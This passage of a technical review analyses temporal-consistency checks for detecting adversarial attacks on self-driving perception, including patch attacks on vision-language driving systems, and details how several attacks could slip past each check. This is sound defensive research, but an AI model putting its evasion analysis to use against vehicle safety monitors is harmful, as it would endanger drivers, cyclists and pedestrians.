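The definition's consequences matter more than these details. The table shows them in an invented scene where the pseudo frame's output contains a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian, all well apart. When an object appears in both outputs, its two boxes have an IoU of 0.9. The middle column reverses the direction and averages over the boxes in the current frame. The last column uses the class-sensitive matching score from the multi-task work described earlier, with an IoU cut-off of 0.5.

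| Change in the current output | AdvIT's box score | Average over current boxes | Matching score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian removed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian relabelled, same box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| False car added | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

AdvIT's score is highly sensitive to a missing object but not at all to a wrong label or an invented object. An attack could leave the score unchanged while making the detector label a stop sign as a different sign, without moving its box, or detect a non-existent car in the road. Extra boxes can even raise the score if they overlap a real object better than the existing boxes do.

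An advantage of ignoring extra boxes is that AdvIT's score does not fall when a real object suddenly comes into view. If a child runs out from behind a van, the current output contains a pedestrian that the pseudo frame's output lacks, which would lower either of the other two scores. A car that used one of those scores would need to tell a real new object from one that isn't there, for example by waiting a few frames to see whether the object persists.

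A nearby object can also partly mask a missing one, because two boxes in the pseudo frame may share the same best match. Suppose the boxes in the worked example belong to two people standing close together, and an attack removes the second person. The first person's box matches itself with an IoU of 1. The second person's box best matches the first person's, with an IoU of 1/3, so the average is 0.67. If each box could be matched only once, the average would be 0.5.

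### What the tests found

AdvIT's supplement does not name its datasets. Only the segmentation results appear to come from driving video. This is an inference from one of the attack targets, which divides the frame into 19 strips with a class label for each, matching the number of classes scored in Cityscapes, a driving dataset. Pose estimation and action recognition, as tested, are not road-scene tasks, and nothing in the supplement links the object detection test to driving. The object detection results are still useful for showing how the box score behaves on video.

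The segmentation attacks were Houdini and DAG, as in the crop-check work. Besides the strips, the targets were the words "ICCV 2019" and a version of the model's own clean output with every class number shifted by a constant. The AUC was 100% for both attacks and all three targets, whether k was 1, 3 or 5. It was also 100% whether the earlier frames were clean or had noise computed separately for each frame.

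The result with attacked earlier frames is good evidence that warping disrupts the noise. If the old noise had kept its full effect, a pseudo frame made from a frame with the "ICCV 2019" target would have produced those words again, roughly matching the current output. But all of these targets replace the output for the entire scene, as in the crop-check tests, so the 100% result is little evidence of how well the check would detect an attack that erases one cyclist.

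Object detection comes closer to that case. Xiao and colleagues ran DAG with two targets, labelled "all" and "person". For "all", the AUC was 100% throughout. For "person" with one earlier frame, it was 99% if that frame was clean and 97% if it was attacked. With five earlier frames, it was 100% in both cases. For pose estimation attacked with Houdini, the AUC was 98% to 100%.

In these tests the noise stayed below a limit of 8, apparently in grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A further experiment used limits of 2, 16 and 32. Segmentation stayed at 100% and pose estimation never fell below 96%, but object detection dropped further. The table gives the AUC for object detection, along with the error of the pseudo frames in the main object detection test.

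| Earlier frames (k) | AUC, limit 2 | AUC, limit 16 | AUC, limit 32 | Pseudo-frame error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% | 0.090 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% | 0.104 |

With one earlier frame and the strongest noise, a randomly chosen attacked frame looks less suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about one time in six. With five earlier frames (k = 5), this happens about one time in twenty. Xiao and colleagues summarise AdvIT as detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames, but for object detection under strong noise, this is true only at k = 5.

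It seems odd that stronger noise is harder to detect. The supplement does not explain this or specify whether the earlier frames carried noise in this experiment. If they did, stronger noise may have survived warping better. The box score could also be partly responsible, since a strong attack may scatter false boxes across the frame, and some will overlap real objects by chance.

### How accurate the pseudo frame has to be

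The error in the last column is the root mean square difference between the pseudo frame and the real one, which is the square root of the average squared difference across pixels. It grows with k because older frames are harder to line up with the current one. For object detection, the error grew by half but the AUC still improved, so the benefit of averaging several comparisons outweighed the poorer quality of each.

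For segmentation, the error was 0.045 with one earlier frame and about 0.06 with five. If these figures are averages over the k pseudo frames, the fourth and fifth frames back must each have had an error of about 0.067. The error barely changed when the earlier frames contained noise.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, 0.045 corresponds to about 11 grey levels out of 255. The difference between the pseudo frame and the real frame is then larger than the adversarial noise. Comparing the two images directly would be of little use, because the warping error would hide the noise. Comparing the model's outputs works because the model tolerates a fairly large error that wasn't designed to fool it, while a smaller error designed by an attacker changes the output completely.

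Xiao and colleagues also degraded the pseudo frames by adding more random noise to the flow. With σ at 0.02, the segmentation error rose to 0.088, and with σ at 0.2 it rose to 0.16, or about 41 grey levels. The AUC stayed at 100% in both cases. The supplement does not give a unit for σ. If it were pixels, a shift of 0.2 could hardly produce an error that large, so σ is probably a fraction of the image size. Anyone rebuilding the check would do better to adjust the noise until the error is similar than to copy σ.

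This tolerance is encouraging, but an AUC of 100% requires only that every clean frame agree slightly better than every attacked one. Attacks that change most of the scene reduce agreement so much that the check can still detect them when the warping is poor, but the same warping errors could easily hide the effect of smaller changes.

### Where warping fails

Ordinary driving produces several kinds of warping error without any attack. The most basic occurs in areas hidden in the earlier frame, such as a strip of pavement behind a parked van. Backward warping still fills the strip, often with a second copy of part of the van. The model may then label the strip "car" in the pseudo frame and "sidewalk" in the current frame.

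Turning causes a similar problem at the edge of the image. Suppose a car turns 90 degrees in three seconds while its camera records 17 frames a second. If the image is 2,048 pixels wide and the focal length is 2,000 pixels, each frame contains a strip about 75 pixels wide that was not in the previous frame. The strip that was not in the fifth frame back is over 350 pixels wide, a sixth of the image. Driving straight ahead causes less of this problem because the view expands outwards, so most of what is at the edge was already visible nearer the centre.

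Nearby objects move furthest between frames. With the same camera, a roadside post 3 metres to one side and Z metres ahead appears 2,000 × 3 / Z pixels from the centre of the image. At 50 km/h, the car covers 0.82 metres per frame. A post now 50 metres ahead has moved 2 pixels since the previous frame, while one 10 metres ahead has moved 45 pixels, and about 174 over five frames. *PAT* states that rebuilding a frame from its neighbours requires a reasonable frame rate and small, continuous motion. Close cyclists and oncoming cars, whose labels matter most, break this condition most often.

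Changes in light cause errors in optical flow even when nothing moves. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), which uses optical flow to spread protective noise through videos of faces, notes that flow algorithms assume an object's pixels keep the same brightness from frame to frame. Suppose the brightness along a wall rises by 10 grey levels per pixel from left to right, and the camera's exposure then makes the whole image 20 levels brighter. A pixel that was at 120 is now at 140. In the earlier frame, the value 140 was two pixels further right, so an algorithm that relies on constant brightness will wrongly infer a movement of two pixels. Low sun, tunnel exits and oncoming headlights cause similar brightness changes, usually in only part of the image. Learned estimators such as FlowNet may tolerate some of these changes, but they too depend on finding similar-looking content in both frames.

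Rain adds a different difficulty because a drop on the windscreen stays in the same place in the image while the street behind it moves, and a single flow value per pixel cannot describe both. Reflections on a wet road also move differently from the road surface. If AdvIT's segmentation test did use Cityscapes, it included neither problem, because that dataset contains no heavy rain.

A builder can mask unreliable pixels, which leaves them out of the score. The usual test computes the flow in both directions and follows each pixel to the earlier frame and back. If the flow leads 6 pixels left and 2 up, and the return flow leads 6 right and 2 down, the pixel ends where it started and counts toward the score. If the return flow leads just 1 pixel right, the pixel ends 5.4 pixels from its start and is probably in a newly uncovered area. *ChordVideo* (2026), a video-editing method, uses such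 masks with a flow network called RAFT. It describes the warping error measured outside hidden areas as standard. AdvIT's supplement mentions no masks, but they would be easy to add for segmentation. For boxes, the check could skip any that lie mostly in a masked area.

Masking also leaves parts of the frame unchecked. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is in a newly uncovered area, which is masked, so the check would miss an attack on that person's label. An attack that corrupts the flow could enlarge the mask and so hide much of the evidence of the attack. It would therefore make sense to flag frames with unusually large masks, although this would cause some false alarms in turns and bad weather.

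Even perfect warping would not make all clean frames agree, because perception models are unstable. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021) tested image classifiers on unmodified video frames and found a substantially larger loss of accuracy than earlier work had suggested. Blur and small distortions in the pseudo frame add to this natural variation. Sahu and colleagues train a network that learns from examples how much variation is normal, so they don't have to specify it. A builder who keeps AdvIT's simple threshold has to measure the variation by running the check on clean footage that includes turns, close traffic, low sun and rain.

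## Comparing predictions directly, without a pseudo frame

Prediction comparison reuses outputs that the car has already computed, so it avoids AdvIT's extra model runs. However, if the model mislabeled an attacked street the first time, prediction comparison uses that wrong output, whereas running the model again on a warped frame may produce the correct label.

### Warping labels instead of pixels

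Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, move the previous frame's labels along the optical flow and measure how well they match the current ones. Let yₜ be the label map of the current frame, yₜ₋₁ that of the previous frame, p the grid of pixel positions and uₜ the flow. The warped label map and the score, called temporal consistency, are

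ŷₜ = nearest(yₜ₋₁, p + uₜ)

TCₜ = mIoU(yₜ, ŷₜ).

The flow maps each pixel to a position in the previous frame, and "nearest" copies the label of the pixel closest to that position. Blending neighbouring pixels works for colours but not for labels. In the usual Cityscapes numbering, person is class 11 and car is 13, so their average would be 12, which is rider.

This lookup needs the flow from the current frame back to the previous one, but the paper describes uₜ as the shift in the opposite direction. If an object had moved 6 pixels to the right, anyone who followed that wording would look up its label 12 pixels too far to the right.

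Varghese and colleagues built the score to monitor ordinary model errors, such as a pedestrian label that flickers on and off. They tested five segmentation networks on three clean Cityscapes videos. The mean score was 0.77 to 0.79 for HRNetv2, the strongest network, and 0.66 to 0.68 for ERFNet, a small one. The score's frame-by-frame correlation with accuracy, measured as mIoU, was between 0.54 and 0.95 on Cityscapes, where they had to use HRNetv2's labels instead of human ones, and between 0.72 and 0.97 on CamVid, a smaller driving dataset with human labels.

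Nobody appears to have published a test of this score on attacked video. An attack that changes the predicted labels across the whole scene should be easy to detect in its first frame, because the old and new labels would hardly match. Smaller attacks look much harder to detect, because they may change the score less than it already varies on clean video. In one short stretch of clean video, the score for single pairs of frames ranged from 0.39 to 0.77, depending on the network and the frame. In the crop-check example, hiding one pedestrian lowered the score by only 0.09.

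Attacks that last many frames are a bigger problem. Suppose an attack removes a pedestrian from the predicted labels in frames 100 through 160. At frame 100, the warped labels contain the pedestrian and the current ones don't, so the score drops. From frame 101 through frame 160, both label maps lack the pedestrian and agree. The score drops again at frame 161, which is clean, because the pedestrian reappears. The score therefore drops at only one of the 61 attacked frames. An attack that produces different wrong labels in every frame would stay detectable throughout. An attack that imposes the same label map on every frame while the street moves would also stay detectable, but only faintly, because warping shifts the previous labels along with the street.

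The choice of flow estimator matters more for a detector than for a monitor, because a detection threshold set with one estimator would not carry over to another. Varghese and colleagues tried four estimators and concluded that their metric is fairly independent of the choice. On Cityscapes, changing the estimator moved a network's mean score by at most 0.07, but on CamVid, ERFNet's mean score was 0.72 with one estimator and 0.88 with another.

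Flow errors can also lower the score when the model has made no mistake. If flow links a road pixel to a car pixel, the labels disagree even when both are right. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (Zhang, Borse and colleagues, 2021) points this out and proposes an alternative that uses no flow. For each pixel, it searches the other frame for the most similar pixel, comparing features from a general image network. It then repeats the search among only the pixels with the same label. If the labels are consistent, both searches find equally good matches. If a pedestrian has been labelled "road", the second search can only match it to a piece of road, and the similarity falls.

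On MIT DriveSeg, a labelled driving video, the most similar pixel belonged to the right class 94.4% of the time. This makes the method less prone to errors when objects come out from behind others. Zhang, Borse and colleagues designed it to evaluate and train segmentation models, so it would need some changes to detect attacks. For example, they average over all pixels, so one missing pedestrian would barely change the average.

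Researchers still use the warped-label score to rate models. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, Varghese, Roß and colleagues (2026) let a transformer use features from earlier frames, which raised mean temporal consistency by up to 9.2 percentage points. More consistent outputs on clean video would allow a stricter threshold. But such a model also carries features from attacked frames into later outputs, which might make the attacker's labels more consistent too.

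The closest work that includes adversarial images aimed to repair the model's output rather than detect the altered frames. *Robust Semantic Video Segmentation through Confidence-based Feature Map Warping* (Sämann, Amende and colleagues, 2019) warps the model's class scores from the two previous frames and blends them in wherever the model was more confident then than it is now. If its confidence at a pixel is 0.6 now and was 0.8 a frame ago (after a small deduction for age), the old scores get a weight of 0.57 and the new ones 0.43. The test used 1,200 fisheye images from a German city, about a third of which contained random patterns, transmission faults or adversarial patterns. The blending clearly improved segmentation on the altered sequence and slightly improved it on the clean one. Confidence was relatively low in the perturbed areas, so a map of the pixels that needed replacing could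 probably also be used to detect altered frames.

### A credibility score for pedestrian boxes

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, apply flow to object detection. Their score, c-flow, rates whether a pedestrian box, or the absence of one, fits the recent motion in that part of the image:

1. For the current frame and several earlier ones, take the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box.
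2. Fit a straight line through these values over time and add up the deviations from it. Call the total ε.
3. Subtract the diagonal of the previous box from that of the current box. Call the difference Δd.
4. Normalise both numbers and compute c-flow = sigmoid(Δd / ε), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A score near 1 is meant to indicate a correct detection, and a score near 0 a pedestrian the detector missed. The reasoning is that a pedestrian's apparent motion normally changes smoothly, and a sudden jump often accompanies an occlusion or something else that makes the detector fail.

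The formula can't be implemented as written. The paper defines ε as the plain sum of the deviations, but deviations from an ordinary least-squares line always sum to zero, so ε is presumably the sum of their sizes. The sigmoid also gives scores near 0 only when the ratio is negative. With Δd at 0.4, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.62, and raising it further only brings the score closer to 0.5. Negative ratios must come from the normalisation, which the paper doesn't describe in detail.

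If the detector returns no box, there is no region in which to measure the flow, so Lyssenko and colleagues reconstruct a box from at least two boxes in the previous five frames. They extend the path of the upper left corner to the current frame and reuse the last known width and height.

The test used 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, a driving dataset, and RetinaNet, an object detector. For pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision, the method caught 88% of the missed detections at a threshold of 0.1 and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the correct ones. At 0.3, it caught at least 94% and wrongly flagged at most 2%. These figures rely on human-drawn boxes for the missed pedestrians. With reconstructed boxes, the method caught about 97% of the misses it had caught with human-drawn ones. The wrongly flagged detections that the team inspected involved distant pedestrians,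 occlusions and badly placed boxes.

All of these misses were ordinary errors, and there seems to be no published test of c-flow on attacks. It might well fail on them, because an attack on the detector need not disturb the flow. The pedestrian keeps walking, the motion stays smooth and ε stays small, which the score is supposed to treat as credible. The reconstructed box looks more useful for detecting attacks than the score. If a pedestrian's boxes stop while the flow at the expected position continues undisturbed, the cause is probably something other than an occlusion.

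### ADAV: outputs half a second apart

ADAV, the defence Mu built around YOLOv5s (a small version of YOLOv5), does not use optical flow. It takes the model's full output, before the clean-up step, for the current frame and for the frame half a second earlier, and computes the mean squared difference between them. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when only the later frame contained an adversarial patch.

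The 25.5 for clean pairs is presumably due largely to motion, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second and ADAV doesn't correct for that. Box coordinates must account for most of the figure, unless Mu used unscaled outputs, because confidences between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The attack works by lowering confidences, so comparing confidences alone might separate clean pairs from attacked ones better.

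ADAV needs a clean output to compare with, so it keeps a queue of the outputs from the last half second, which is 15 frames at BDD100K's frame rate. If the difference stays below the threshold, the current output joins the queue unchanged. If not, ADAV tries to remove the patch:

1. Compute how strongly each pixel of the current frame affects the difference between the two outputs. This is a gradient, obtained by working backwards through the network.
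2. Add up these values in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels.
3. Mark every square whose total exceeds the median by more than a set multiple of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the totals.
4. Paint the marked squares in a neutral colour, run the model again and put the new output in the queue.

The third step guards against false alarms. A sudden change in light may make the outputs differ a lot, but it affects the whole image, so no square should stand out. ADAV then leaves the frame more or less unchanged.

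Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean BDD100K videos and on copies of them with a patch pasted in, 240,000 frames in all. The patch entered between one and ten seconds into each copy and varied from 0.2 to 2 times its original size. For patches above 0.8 times the original size, ADAV detected 95% of the attacked frames, and its accuracy was 0.88. For smaller patches, it detected 52% of the attacked frames, and its accuracy was 0.67.

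These results are worse than the averages suggest. If the differences were normally distributed, a threshold of about 38 would misclassify only about 2.5% of clean pairs and 2.5% of attacked pairs. But Mu chose the threshold that gave the best object detection after masking, not the best separation, and accepted extra false alarms because masking often does little harm to a clean frame. Errors in the queue may also have contributed.

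The "large" patches also take up a sizeable part of the image. The original patch covered 9.8% of the model's input, so one with sides 0.8 times as long covers about 6%, roughly like a poster on the back of a nearby lorry. Mu argues that small patches matter less because they are much weaker. That is fair for an attack meant to erase everything, but a weak patch could still cause a crash by hiding one cyclist.

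The table compares ADAV with three defences that alter every image without checking for an attack. It lists mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the model finds more of the labelled objects and adds fewer false boxes.

| Defence | mAP with patch | mAP on clean video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 |
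| Universal defence frame | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 |

ADAV recovers a bit more than half of the mAP lost to the patch and lowers mAP only slightly on clean video. Most BDD100K videos have object boxes for only one frame, and the paper does not state which frames it used for mAP, so these figures may be based on far fewer images than the detection rates.

### When the reference is already wrong

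ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean. If that is in doubt, Mu suggests cleaning it with local gradient smoothing, which dampens dense, high-contrast patterns. The patch never appeared in the first second of the test videos, so the results do not measure how well ADAV works when the opening half second contains the patch.

If a car starts up behind a parked lorry that carries the patch, neither the first outputs nor the later ones contain any objects. The difference between them is small, so ADAV raises no alarm and keeps adding attacked outputs to the queue.

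Things could get worse when the lorry drives away, because cars and pedestrians reappear in the output, the difference jumps and ADAV treats a clean frame as attacked. The pixels with the most influence on the difference now belong to real road users, and if they stand out enough, ADAV paints over them. The output for the painted frame, again with few objects, joins the queue and serves as a reference half a second later. In principle, this could continue as long as there are objects to paint over. A builder could limit the damage by emptying the queue when alarms last more than a few seconds. Local gradient smoothing would help only partly at the start, since it raised mAP under attack to just 0.30.

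An attack that ADAV misses during the drive would have the same effect, because the undetected output becomes a reference. Patches that start small seem the most likely to be missed. At 50 km/h, a sign 40 metres ahead grows by only about a fifth in half a second, so its influence could build up in steps that each stay below the threshold. Mu's patches grew and shrank smoothly, but the paper does not separate those whose influence built up gradually from those that entered at full strength.

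The queue still improves on comparing neighbouring frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, and the paper concludes that requiring three to five frames to agree would not help. Comparing each output only with the previous one would detect just the start and end of such a failure, whereas ADAV can keep detecting it while its references stay clean.

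Checks on other sensors have the same gap. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares these predictions with the LiDAR detections. The check caught 98% of fake cars, but the paper leaves attacks that span successive frames to future work.

A detector can avoid the problem by not using an earlier frame. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the outputs of two models on the same image, so a patch that has been in view from the start is not in itself a problem. The paper also reports detecting a physical patch designed to disrupt traffic sign detection. A car could use a check like this to decide whether its first half second of video is fit to serve as a reference.

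### AD²: a learned comparison

Sahu and colleagues use a neural network, AD², for the whole comparison. It takes the camera images as input, not the perception model's output, so it compares predictions only in a loose sense. They chose this approach because end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands, may not provide any boxes or labels to compare.

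The input is six images, taken by the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments 0.05 seconds apart. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A transformer layer then relates the three cameras at each moment, and another relates the two moments. The last layer classifies the result as clean, blur, ghost objects (added as faint noise) or coloured stripes.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one CARLA route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test sample correctly. The training data included all three attacks, produced by the same simulation methods, so the result shows only that AD² recognises attacks it was trained on when they occur on a new route.

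It is less clear that AD² does this by checking consistency. The data contain four kinds of pairs: both moments clean, both attacked, only the first attacked, and only the second attacked. The correct answer always refers to the second moment. A detector that measured only the amount of change would confuse a steady attack with a steady clean scene, and the start of an attack with its end. To get a perfect score, a detector therefore needs some information about what an attacked image looks like.

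Results from the other methods in the same test suggest that this knowledge may be nearly enough. CyberDet, which classifies single images from differences between neighbouring pixels, reached 98.1% accuracy. A simple measure of sharpness detected every blurred image and wrongly flagged under 1% of the others. AD²'s lead over CyberDet is therefore less than two percentage points, and it might come from a better image classifier rather than from the comparison across cameras and moments. In the published examples, all three cameras are under attack at once, so their views may not contradict each other much.

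An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and test it again, would help settle this, but neither the paper nor its supplement includes one. The paper mentions only that two moments worked well enough to make longer sequences unnecessary. The obvious experiments are to train AD² on a single moment, to train it on a single camera, and to leave one attack out of training and test whether AD² still detects it.

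Two methods in the comparison are closer to that last experiment because they learn only what clean images look like and flag whatever deviates. Both separated blurred images from clean ones perfectly, but did no better than chance on ghost objects (an AUC of 50%) and only slightly better on stripes (about 63%). They lack AD²'s comparison modules, so AD² might do better on an unseen attack, but nobody has shown that it does.

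A learned check can also work on the perception model's outputs. PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), compares an object's class with the way its bounding box moves. According to *FlyTrap* (2025), which attacked the method on camera drones, a recurrent network takes the object's boxes from the last ten frames and predicts what kind of object would move that way. If the perception model labels the object a person but its boxes move like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

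In real-world experiments with patches displayed on a screen or projected, it detected 96% of attacks on average. It needs no clean reference, because a wrong label can contradict the object's motion no matter how long the label has been there. But it needs a box to follow, so it can't detect an attack that removes the box, like the one ADAV was built for.

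## Which perturbations are caught on driving data

Most published tests of these checks use one kind of perturbation, noise computed separately for each frame. The way a check works often suggests how it would perform on other kinds, but few researchers have tested this on driving data.

### Noise computed for each frame

The crop check and the flow check both work well when the noise changes labels across the whole scene. Three teams tested the crop check on Cityscapes or BDD100K with 50 pairs of crops and got an AUC of 89% to 100%. AdvIT, the flow check, reached 100%, probably on Cityscapes, but only its inventors have reported segmentation results for it. When the attacker altered only the background to erase vehicles and people, Nakka and Salzmann found that the crop check performed close to chance. There is no comparable figure for the flow check on driving video.

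The attacker's goal also matters. Maag and colleagues point out that the original tests of the crop check used only images altered to produce one particular output. An attacker may instead accept any wrong labels, as in the untargeted form of the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which takes repeated small steps that raise the model's error. When Maag and colleagues used this attack on DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation model, the model predicted only a few classes, often with little uncertainty over large connected areas.

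If the model's predictions for two overlapping crops both collapse into the same few classes, the predictions agree and the crop check passes the frame. The flow check should catch more of these frames, because warping weakens the noise and the model should then label more of the pseudo frame correctly. Both expectations still need to be tested.

Comparing predictions should flag the first attacked frame. After that, detection depends on whether the wrong outputs keep changing. Mu expects ADAV's first stage to detect noise whenever the outputs stop matching, but tested only adversarial patches, arguing that noise is harder to use against real cars.

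An attacker can also leave most frames unchanged. Sahu and colleagues added ghost-object noise to the cameras of Transfuser, one of their two simulated driving systems. Noise in every frame cut its driving score from 100 to 23.4, and noise in every fourth frame cut it to 1.1. The lower score under the sparser attack probably means little, because results varied a good deal between settings, and Interfuser, the other system, sometimes scored higher under attack than without it. Still, attacking about two frames a second was enough to cause dangerous driving. Isolated attacked frames like these are the easiest for a flow check to catch, because the frames just before them are clean.

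### The same noise in every frame

Universal noise is harder to reason about because it doesn't depend on the exact pixels underneath. That removes one of the reasons warping and cropping disrupt ordinary noise.

The flow check most clearly misses noise when the car has stopped, because the pseudo frame then repeats the previous frame's noise in the same place and the check finds no mismatch. This matters for a car waiting at a crossing, because Metzen and colleagues designed their noise to remove pedestrians from the model's output.

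When the car moves, warping shifts the old noise along with the street, but the shift is small straight ahead. With the camera from the earlier examples, which has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, in a car at 50 km/h, a pedestrian who is now 40 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side has moved about one pixel in the image since the previous frame and about five pixels over the last five frames. A convolutional model also responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it is in the image, so slightly shifted noise may well still fool the model. Warping should disrupt the noise more towards the sides, where the flow is large and changes quickly from pixel to pixel.

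It is unclear whether the crop check would catch the noise. The noise might survive in both crops and produce the same wrong labels, or it might lose enough of its effect that the labels differ. Prediction comparison should detect the noise only when it first appears. An attacker who controls the link between camera and computer could switch the noise on before the journey starts, leaving no clean output to compare with.

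Maag and colleagues tested universal noise on Cityscapes, but against their own uncertainty detector. One version made the model output a fixed street scene, and the other removed people from the output. On DeepLabv3+, the fixed scene was among the harder targeted attacks to detect, because the model labelled large areas with high confidence. Attacks that deleted a class were surprisingly easy to detect, with an AUC between 80% and 100%.

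### Adversarial patches

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT only on faint noise, reasoning that anything stronger would be visible and easy to detect. Man and colleagues object that nobody looks at the images in a self-driving car, so an attacker doesn't need to keep the change faint. They also argue that adversarial patches can defeat AdvIT, because a patch keeps the flow consistent from frame to frame. They did not measure this, but the argument is sound once all the earlier frames contain the patch, because warping then carries the patch into the pseudo frame.

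The flow check can still catch the first few frames after the patch starts to work. Suppose the check compares each frame's output with those of the five previous frames and averages the scores, and that two outputs score 0.9 when they agree and 0.3 when only one is wrong. The first attacked frame scores 0.3 because all five previous frames are clean. The third follows three clean frames and two attacked ones, so it scores 0.54. The fifth scores 0.78, and the score returns to 0.9 from the sixth onward. At 17 frames a second, a patch that works for four seconds affects 68 frames, and the check would probably flag the first three or four.

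The published measurements cover the other two checks. When Nakka and Salzmann placed a patch at the centre of the frame, the crop check reached an AUC of only 65% on one network. ADAV detected 95% of frames with large patches and 52% of those with small ones.

PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, has the best results outside simulation, but only for attacks that change an object's class. It detected 43 of 45 attacks on the road (96%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

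Earlier frames can also help in a different way. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023), in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, describe ACAT, which follows a patch once another defence has found it in a single frame. Patches tend to produce unusually strong activations in certain channels of the network, so ACAT works out which channels those are:

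1. For each channel in an early layer, take the mean activation inside the patch and subtract the mean outside it.
2. Set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1.
3. In the next frame, use these numbers as weights when adding up the channels, which gives a heat map where the patch stands out.
4. Mask the hot area, finish running the model and update the weights for the following frame.

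A channel that averages 0.8 inside the patch and 0.2 outside gets 0.6 before rescaling, while one that averages 0.3 inside and 0.5 outside gets zero. ACAT is well suited to patches that stay in view for seconds, because it needs the slower defence only at the start. But if that defence misses the patch, ACAT cannot track it.

### Patches that work for several seconds

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, from March 2026, measured how long a patch can keep a driving system producing wrong outputs. It tested three vision-language driving systems in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the patch is on a bus shelter, and the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across. In the other, the patch is on a billboard beside a motorway, and the attacker wants a car travelling at 85 km/h to turn right into a concrete barrier.

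With the patch, the systems recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, while without it they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3%. The longest run of wrong recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 sampled frames, depending on the system and scenario. The test sampled one frame every half second, so a run of that length lasts three to four seconds, or more than 50 video frames at 17 frames a second.

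The motorway figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports, apparently for both scenarios, that the patches worked only from 5 to 30 metres away. At 85 km/h the car covers those 25 metres in about a second, long enough for two or three samples, but the average runs on the motorway were about seven samples long. Perhaps the car slowed down or the samples were closer together. The figures for the crossing fit better, because at 30 km/h the car takes three seconds to cover the same distance.

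The paper concludes that temporal filtering is ineffective against these attacks, but this is inferred from the length of the errors, not from testing a filter. The errors last six to eight frames, so a rule that waits out brief errors by requiring three to five frames to agree would accept them. The conclusion is right for such a rule, but a flow check works differently. It raises an alarm when the output changes and the scene has not, so it depends on how a failure begins, and long failures begin as abruptly as short ones.

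Suppose the model mentions the pedestrian in two samples but not in the next seven. A filter that waits for three matching samples accepts the wrong description at the fifth sample. A comparison with the previous sample raises an alarm two samples sooner, at the third, but none after that. One early alarm may be enough if the car then slows down and relies less on the camera for several seconds. If the car drops the alarm as soon as two outputs agree again, the paper's pessimistic conclusion is justified.

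A pedestrian who steps out after the bus-shelter patch comes into view, at about 30 metres, may also never appear in an earlier output, which would leave no change to detect. Because these systems produce text, a check would need a way to score how well two descriptions agree. The paper's measure of similarity in meaning is a candidate. Descriptions with and without the patch scored 0.49 to 0.67 on it, but the paper does not report how similar the descriptions of successive clean frames are, so a threshold cannot yet be set.

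One of the systems, LeapVAD, also produced descriptions that contradicted its recommendations. At the crossing, it recommended the unsafe action in 68% of attacked frames, but its descriptions contained a word such as "pedestrian" or "crossing" in 48%, so the two overlapped in at least 16%. Comparing the description with the recommended action would not require an earlier frame.

### Camouflage that changes with the viewing angle

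*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that avoids the sudden change caused by a patch that makes objects vanish. The attack covers a vehicle in a fixed pattern that looks different as the viewing angle changes, and the model places the vehicle's 3D box a little further from its true position in each frame. These shifts make the vehicle appear to be cutting in on the passing car.

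The test used 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras, and the team added the pattern to the images digitally. The average shift grew over three frames from 0.12 to 0.29 to 0.52 metres. The team counted hard braking as a success. The often-quoted success rate of 87.5% comes from one group of eight scenarios, in which the team optimised and tested the pattern on the same scenes. On scenes not used for optimisation, the success rate averaged 55% with one tracking and planning system and 62% with another.

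Neither a flow check nor a prediction comparison is likely to detect such a small change. Suppose the shift is sideways and the vehicle is 1.9 metres wide. Between the second and third frames the error grows by 0.23 metres, so the two boxes still have an IoU of (1.9 − 0.23) / (1.9 + 0.23) = 0.78. If the frame contains nine other objects that each score 0.90, the average drops only to 0.89, a smaller change than ordinary warping errors cause.

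The attack also keeps the box's size, direction and confidence close to their true values and aims for equal steps between frames. PercepGuard would probably accept the result, because cutting in is normal motion for a car. Ju and colleagues mention checks on temporal and physical consistency as possible defences that would reduce the problem without removing it, but they tested none.

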